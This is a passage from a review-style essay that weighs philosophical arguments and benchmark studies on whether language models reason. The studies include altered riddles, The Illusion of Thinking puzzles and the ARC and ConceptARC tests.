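where V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. And where y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens, the model should almost always produce it:

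κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

A perfectly logical model could have ε and δ equal to zero. But training to predict text rewards matching the text, whether or not either number is small. Højer concludes that any logic in the output is the logic of the data, and that researchers should call the process "inference" instead of reasoning. He means statistical inference, which is generalising from a sample, not the philosophers' sense of a step in reasoning.

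Describing a language model as a Markov kernel is correct but too broad. A program that reads a short proof and always judges it correctly is also a Markov kernel, and so is a person with no lasting memory who reads a page and writes the next word. With 50,000 possible tokens and a context limit of only 1,000 tokens, a model has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length states. No table could list a prediction for each, so the network has to compute its predictions, and the description doesn't specify how.

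In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner call the step from "it only predicts tokens" to "it can't reason" a redescription fallacy. They compare it to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. They add that such an argument can be valid if there is evidence that a system of that description can't do the thing in question. Højer doesn't have that evidence. He writes that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure, though he thinks recent research suggests they can't.

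*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a similar complaint about critics who cite the failures of early Markov models, which counted short sequences of words. It compares them to someone who uses the Wright brothers' first flights to argue that jets can't cross the Atlantic. Højer grants that the simple models are much less powerful, but asks whether the added complexity should change how people think of the process.

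Højer's point that training guarantees nothing still holds. Rewards for correct answers may reduce δ on the kinds of problem used in training, but they don't guarantee that it stays small elsewhere. Human reasoning has no such guarantee either. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists from whom Højer takes the idea of invariance, showed that people's choices change with the wording of a problem.

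### Explanations that nobody has checked

Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained is using abduction, which means inferring a cause from its effects. In a more demanding version, inference to the best explanation, the person also compares rain with other possibilities, such as a sprinkler. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason this way. They say a model predicts words based on text in which people explained things, so its output has the form of an explanation, but it has no concept of truth and doesn't check its suggestions against the world.

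Floridi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil and ends, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation", though the user hasn't described anything except the cold. They say the model adds this sentence because people often end explanations that way. The example illustrates well how a model could seem to weigh evidence without doing so. But they present it as something a model might say, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

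Some models outperform people on reasoning tests. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues reply that the models may have seen many similar examples and can fail when the format changes slightly, which they take as a sign that the models didn't understand. Gilestro objects to Floridi's earlier work, arguing that if one assumes intelligence requires processing meanings and describes models as processing only form, then models aren't intelligent whatever they do.

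The point about checking is better because it rests on a difference people can observe. A doctor who suspects a disease can order a blood test, but a model on its own can't. Floridi and colleagues say that adding tools for verification would only prove their point, but then their argument applies mainly to models without tools. It is also weaker in mathematics, where someone can check a proof just by reading it. They reply that when a reasoning model writes out checks, it is still only completing text. That is true, but completing text might be a way of checking.

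### A proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is impossible in practice. They accept that cognition may be a kind of computation. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as they like from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with a behaviour, and who wants a learning method that finds a program whose behaviour approximately matches D. They conclude that this problem is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic amount would be enough.

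*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a flaw in the proof. The informal argument is about human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Some of these distributions are probably very hard to learn, since good encryption depends on patterns that a computer can produce easily but nobody can learn to predict. It doesn't follow that English is hard to learn. Repairing the proof would require showing that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and *Barriers* argues that any proof of this style faces fundamental obstacles. It also says that nobody has proved that learning will succeed.

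Kempt and Lavie accept the proof but reply that models can already correct themselves, which suggests that models are more capable than the proof implies. Examples of self-correction wouldn't refute the proof if it were sound. The proof's scope is a better reason to doubt that it bears on reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues consider human behaviour as a whole, but a model could reason well about algebra without reproducing most of what people do.

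### Heaps, degrees and separate lines

None of these arguments draws a line that everyone has reason to accept, and there may not be a single sharp line. The ancient paradox of the heap shows why that is less of a problem than it seems. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But repeating that step often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Some philosophers respond that a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know that number. Others say that there is no fact of the matter in borderline cases, or that "this is a heap" can be partly true.

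The same paradox arises for a series of language models in which Højer's δ falls from nearly 1 to 0 in steps of a thousandth. No single step seems to turn a model that doesn't reason into one that does, yet it would be a mistake to conclude that they all reason or that none do. Ten thousand grains are clearly a heap even if some smaller piles are borderline. Likewise, finding some borderline models wouldn't show that the difference between people and models has disappeared.

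Having a property to some degree differs from being a borderline case. We can measure a person's height exactly and still be unsure whether to call them tall, because the word "tall" is vague. Similarly, researchers could measure δ precisely and still disagree about how small it must be before they call a model's behaviour reasoning.

There may also be several lines between human and model reasoning. Gilestro lists properties that a serious critic might say models lack, including a body, goals of their own, participation in social life and a connection between words and perception. A model could acquire one of these without the others. A model that got better at unfamiliar problems might meet the standard Buckner applies to his lioness without getting any closer to Boghossian's. Several lines fit the disagreements better than a single vague one, because philosophers who know the same facts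 about a model often differ over which properties matter.

Everyday language may change in the meantime. Masley (2026) notes in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that "computer" used to be a job title. People also say that a forklift lifts things, though once only people and animals did. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That hasn't happened, and Masley thinks people have become wary of speaking that way.

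Masley thinks the dispute is about more than words, because people draw conclusions from the words they use. Someone who says that AI can't really think may infer that it will never discover anything new. Masley thinks that describing a machine in human terms can lead people to overestimate its abilities, while avoiding those terms can lead people to underestimate them. This is sensible guidance for choosing words, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning is only a matter of ability.

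### Moving the goalposts

The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for observing that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Gilestro makes the same complaint about chess, Go, professional exams and mathematical olympiads, which people treated as signs of intelligence until machines did well at them. He says that when models passed the Turing test, some people who had taken it seriously began calling it a test of deception or fluency.

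The usual answer is that these were poor tests all along. The dates support this for the Turing test, because Block and Searle published their objections more than forty years before GPT-4.5, when no machine was close to passing, so they can't have invented them to avoid conceding. Other critics may have taken the test more seriously, but to show that any of them moved the goalposts, one has to find the same person accepting a test before a machine passed it and rejecting it afterwards.

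Gilestro's strongest example is Floridi, who in 2023 cited language models' failures at simple mathematics and the Turing test as evidence that they lack intelligence. Models have since improved at both, and Gilestro says that Floridi now judges them by how they work rather than how well they perform, but reaches the same verdict. That criticism is fair if Floridi based his verdict on the failures. If he used them only to illustrate an argument about meaning, the improvement doesn't weaken that argument, but it also means the failures were never strong evidence for his verdict.

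Gilestro also accuses researchers of a double standard. In a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, six models judged the credibility of news sources and agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. The researchers called the models' success an "illusion of knowledge". Gilestro is right that it would be strange to call the people's guesses better judgement. But the models' training data may include a great deal about the reputations of news outlets, so the researchers could be right that the models succeeded by association.

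Some evidence suggests that ordinary people are biased against reasoning they attribute to AI. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for choices, some written by people and some by language models, and guessed which were which. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with the justifications they believed came from AI, whatever the real source. This doesn't show that researchers share the bias.

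Enthusiasts can change their standards to protect their view too. Early models often said that "strawberry" has two r's. Gilestro points out that models read tokens instead of letters, so the mistake may reveal little about their reasoning. But someone who blames every failure on the tokens, the prompt or the age of the model no longer accepts any failure as evidence that models don't reason.

Gilestro asks critics to name in advance a practical test that would change their minds, and to accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal. Højer's two measures, ε and δ, could provide such a test. A critic could choose changes that leave a problem's logic alone, test people on the same problems, and say beforehand how small ε and δ would have to be to change the critic's mind, while an enthusiast could say how large they would have to be to count against the models.

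## Tests that alter familiar problems

Researchers have run rough versions of such a test for several years. They take a problem that models can solve, change it in a way that shouldn't trouble anyone who can reason about it, and see whether accuracy falls.

The method is older than computers. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, which should have made no difference to a horse that could add. Hans was responding to small movements that people made without realising as the taps reached the right number. Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a cautionary tale in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and recommends testing AI with methods that psychologists use on babies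 and animals.

Some alterations, such as renaming the people in a word problem, leave the required reasoning unchanged. Others keep the problem recognisable but change the answer, so that a memorised answer is wrong. In either case, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model had relied on having seen the original problem.

A lower score on an altered problem doesn't prove that a model memorized the original, because the new version may be harder for everyone. To rule out such explanations, Millière and Buckner recommend new materials and careful controls. Researchers can test whether the alteration made the problem harder by giving people both versions, but several of the best-known studies didn't include this comparison.

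### Letter strings, number bases and kiwis

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters, such as: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? The answer is i j k m, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet.

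Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with made-up alphabets. If m and x trade places, for example, part of the alphabet runs k l x n, and moving the last letter of i j k l one place along gives i j k x instead of i j k m. People did well with both kinds of alphabet, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply with the made-up ones.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly at the time. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run a program, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. So GPT-4's difficulty was at least partly with counting rather than with seeing the analogy. But people hadn't needed a program, so they and GPT-4 still differed in what they could do unaided.

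Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 and other models to add in base 9, for example, and to judge chess openings as if knights and bishops had traded places. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where columns carry at nine, so 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, as does 2 + 6 + 1. The models generally did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the originals, which suggests that they were neither only reciting nor using a fully general procedure. People would probably do worse in base 9 too, at least if they had to hurry, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure this.

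In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Accuracy usually fell, by several percentage points for some small models but by less than one point for GPT-4o.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% to 63%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored only 77%. Some pupils might also subtract the five, because nearly every number in a school problem matters, but the study had no human comparison to show how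 many would.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave the same altered problems to people and to newer models. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday, but a model that recognises the riddle may still bring up the horse.

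The researchers altered thirty riddles in this way. They put both versions to nine models, ten times each, and gave 100 adults six questions each. The models averaged 84.9% correct on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a riddle was memorised, the more likely models were to solve the original and the less likely they were to solve the altered version. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because it connects the mistakes on the altered riddles to recall of the originals.

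The comparison with people is harder to interpret. People mostly take questions literally, and the altered riddles mostly have literal answers, so people could do well on them out of habit. Habit isn't the whole explanation, since people looked for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles but only 11.6% of the altered ones. But the models' rate fell too, from 82.7% on the real riddles to 49.7% on the altered ones.

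The models also differed greatly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right, compared with 65.8% for people, and usually gave the straightforward answer when a question had no trick. For that model, most of the gap had already closed. All the models were tested with their reasoning modes off, so the results don't show how well they handle altered riddles when they can write out steps first.

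### The Illusion of Thinking

Another way to alter a familiar puzzle is to make it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models at Apple on four puzzles that keep the same rules at any size:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one.
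- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row trade sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. They can't move backwards.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor can be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

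Tower of Hanoi grows fastest. To move n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its V3 model. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero.

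As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models then only had to carry out the steps, but they failed at about the same size as before on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

The number of moves a puzzle required didn't predict where models would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake. In River Crossing, it made a mistake after about four moves and failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They conclude that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise. They didn't test people,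 so the study can't show how many could write out the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and small errors

In the same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, which made them impossible to solve, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them.

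Lawsen also pointed out that the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for N disks takes roughly 10(2ᴺ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000, more than the models could produce.

These were real faults, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But the collapse remained, beginning at seven or eight disks and at three pairs.

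Lawsen accepts that most models failed at Tower of Hanoi well before they ran out of tokens, and suggests that they cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but a model that stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require. They also ran R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed.

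In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is fair, but the trial still suggests that the models knew the method and had trouble carrying it out. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help.

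Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation of how models go wrong when carrying out long, repetitive tasks. They propose that the attention mechanism is always slightly inaccurate, that these inaccuracies add up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Under some further assumptions, they derive a formula for accuracy, a:

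a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here c is the length of the task, r is a measure of the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model might plausibly go wrong. The symbols Γ and γ stand for two standard mathematical functions, the gamma function and its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for length 100, 22% for length 200 and 6% for length 400. Accuracy can therefore stay close to perfect and then fall steeply as tasks get longer, even though the model works in the same slightly noisy way throughout.

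Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with two Gemini 2.5 models and R1. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. One slip in a thousand moves wouldn't show that a person can't reason, and the same goes for a model. But the formula is meant for repetitive tasks, so it doesn't explain Claude's failure at an eleven-move River Crossing, where the hard part is finding the moves.

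### Reruns on newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong", and blamed a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now out of date. He said models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue". The Quanta essay gives no figures to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) reran three of Apple's puzzles along with six others, but the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5 Pro. River Crossing showed clear progress: GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable as the puzzles grew, while most other models' accuracy collapsed. In Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, but it lasted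 longest as difficulty rose on Checker Jumping and a set of logic problems.

The uneven results suggest that the models hadn't acquired a general ability to follow rules, because if they had, the same models should have done best on most of the puzzles. However, Utsho and colleagues count an answer as a collapse if the model doesn't finish it within the token budget, so some of these failures may again be due to the length of the answers.

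Subbarao Kambhampati calls the length of problem that a model can handle its "inference horizon". He told Quanta Magazine that newer models have extended it unevenly, and that they probably did so by training on more examples and better rewards without learning the underlying algorithms. But on Raju and Netrapalli's account, a model with less noise would also handle longer problems. So even if GPT-5.5 and later models solve much bigger puzzles, that won't show which explanation is right. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab got results similar to Apple's, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

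### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Models also fail at short, easy tasks. In the 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Peiyang Song, Pengrui Han and Noah Goodman report that such failures persist despite the models' progress. They attribute some to the way models are built and trained, and find others only in particular subjects. They also describe failures of robustness, in which a minor change to a question changes the result. Because the survey draws on studies of several generations of models, it can't show which of these failures the newest models still have.

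Much more recently, in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one leading model in mid-2026 had got it wrong and at least three of four people had solved it. Each question has three variants that change details such as the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The exam therefore has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

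The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a family of four questions only if the model answers all of them correctly on each of four tries. On that score the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have been right on all sixteen tries in a family only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

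Failures were usually limited to one question in a family, often the same one for different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three questions. The models evidently had the general ability that the family tests, but something about that variant made them fail.

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. A model that miscounts the keys on a ring may then reason correctly from the wrong number. Writing more steps doesn't help much with these misreadings. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks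 but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

On short written problems, the best models have nearly closed the gap. Four of the top five scored 96% or more on the mathematical and symbolic families, even by the strict standard. These tasks include rearranging strings and following rules unrelated to what the symbols mean. GPT-4 failed at a similar task with made-up alphabets. Most of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues finished writing the questions, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them.

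The model still sometimes answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. In 8% of its wrong answers, it gave the textbook solution to an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1% of all its answers, but many of the questions had no familiar version.

The 86% doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because Kelly and colleagues never gave people the variants or asked them the same question twice. The people in the study worked without calculators and got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. If people's errors were spread at random, they would get all sixteen answers right only about 21% of the time. Their errors probably cluster too, so the true figure could be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

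People and models find different things hard. Among all the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered, people did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, with 76%, and best on visual ones, with 84%. On the final questions, models showed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks down to 83% on visual ones. But some of the people's mistakes resembled those that models make. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

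## Abstract puzzles solved for intended and unintended reasons

A model may do well even on an altered problem because it has trained on something similar. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test in which every problem has its own rule.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of cells in up to ten colours. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to recolour every object inside a frame. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

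Memorising answers helps little because the next puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of his 1,000 puzzles unpublished. Wide reading shouldn't help much either, because the puzzles are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that the world contains objects, which can be counted and can be above or inside one another. Solvers also need to assume that a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one that fits equally well. Chollet chose these assumptions to be as close as possible to those people are born with, so the test measures how well a system generalises in the way people do.

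### From 54% to 100%

In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54% of a set of secret ARC puzzles, well short of the 85% needed for the grand prize. Chollet and colleagues then tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a different set, and it solved 76% at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort. People average 64% on the published puzzles, which are somewhat easier, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

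The original test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, contains only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the first ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24%. A year later the winning entry solved 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Over several levels, the player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it. People can solve all the games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the standard setup and 100%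 in the adapted one.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so it can keep using them. OpenAI had found in July that these two changes tripled an earlier model's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing a game doesn't forget everything except their notes between moves. In either case, the 100% is a score for the model and the software around it together.

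These scores show that models now match or beat people on tests designed to favour people, but not how the models do it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 by having several copies of a language model write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the results. Few people would solve a puzzle that way. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

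### Removing the top and bottom objects

Beger, Melanie Mitchell and their colleagues tried to find out what rules the models were using by asking the models to state them. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles that Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. It has thirty puzzles for each of sixteen concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each had to give both the finished grid and a rule in plain English.

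In one puzzle, several coloured objects lie one above another, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." The models received the same grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. Claude gave essentially the same rule.

Gemini's rule was to find the connected shapes, sort them by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for every demonstration, but only because the top and bottom shapes happened to come first in that order. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so the rule could have failed on the same shapes in different colours. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

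Beger and colleagues classified each rule by hand. They called Claude's rule correct and intended, Gemini's correct but unintended, and o3's incorrect. "Correct" here means only that a rule fits the demonstrations.

An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the task is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, put them in ascending order and take the second. This gave the right answer, so ordinary scoring would have counted it as a success at finding the middle.

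### What the rules add to the scores

When given the puzzles as text and allowed to run Python, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of them, compared with 73% for people. Gemini managed 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. GPT-4o, an older model not trained in reasoning, got only 8.3%, so the newer models did much better by this measure.

The models gave unintended or incorrect rules for their correct answers more often than people did, a difference the scores don't show. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with such a rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, compared with about 7% of people's. Nearly all of the difference between o3 and people was in unintended rules, which accounted for 21% of o3's correct answers and 3% of people's. Incorrect rules accounted for 6% and 4%.

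With images instead of digits, accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3, 6.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemini. But the models often found the intended rule and then failed to draw the right grid. o3 produced the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and Gemini for 23.5%, about four times as many as it solved. Their grids were the wrong size, had objects slightly out of place or had the wrong colours. So if competence means grasping the intended idea, accuracy overstated the models' competence with text and understated it with images.

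A model's stated rule might not be how it arrived at its answer, but the two are probably connected. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of cases, including when both were wrong. However, when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model always solves a puzzle, though the overall proportion of rules in each category was stable.

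The comparison with people has bigger problems, because the human data came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw coloured images, not digits. People working from rows of digits might also notice that the larger number always wins, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction, and that this claim fails whatever people would do with digits. The reply is sound, but the study still can't show how much of the difference in rules comes from the solver and how much from the format.

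The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers, because they were missing or unclear. If all of these had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, instead of 7%. That is very unlikely, since people who understand a puzzle often explain it badly, and 91% of the human rules that could be classified were the intended ones. Still, 7% is a minimum. The 2023 study kept no rules for people's wrong answers, so those can't be compared.

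All three models are now well over a year old, and their makers have released much stronger ones. Beger and colleagues ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, to see whether it depended on the digits. They replaced each digit in the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a symbol such as "?" or "#", which left the puzzles' meaning unchanged. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, and accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 fell from about 23% to about 15%.

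Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits, probably by training on ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* raises a similar worry about models' prior knowledge of the test. But symbols may also be harder for a model to read accurately, whatever it trained on, and Beger and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 also kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score with symbols in place of digits, so most of its performance didn't depend on digits.

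### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new puzzles by combining three parts. A layout sets the scene, a selector picks out some of the objects, and an action changes them. For example, the layout might show a yellow frame surrounded by red dots, the selector might pick whatever is inside the frame, and the action might turn it green. With a different selector, the same scene becomes a puzzle about "above and below".

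The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each of the sixteen concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, so a rule that works by coincidence has more chances to fail. The researchers checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

The tests covered only models whose weights anyone can download, which excludes the strongest ones. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It scored 83% on finding the centre, but only 33% on counting and 36% on telling same from different.

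Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, so in about 70% of the puzzles it got some right and some wrong. If it had either understood a puzzle or not, it would have solved all ten grids or none. Random slips don't explain the results either, because with a 63.48% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. It seems to have had a reliable method for some puzzles and, for many others, either a rule that worked only part of the time or a good rule that it applied unreliably, though the scores don't show which.

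A further experiment suggests that partial rules are at least possible. Mondorf and colleagues trained a very small network, with 18 million weights, on the demonstrations alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58.3% when given 24, far more than any of the language models. Extra examples help by ruling out patterns that fit the first few only by coincidence. ARC's design assumes that people need only a few examples because they already expect the right kinds of rule.

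Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token in a text. The researchers recorded these lists at the end of the third demonstration, when the model had seen enough to work out the rule. They then measured how often two puzzles that share a property have more similar lists than two that don't. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

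In Qwen's early layers, the puzzles closest together were those with similar layouts, while in the middle layers they were those with the same action, such as moving, removing or recolouring objects. The figure for actions peaked at 73.4%, compared with 64.5% for the sixteen concepts and 57.7% for selectors. Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only puzzles with similar visual features, and the peak fell only slightly, to 71.6%.

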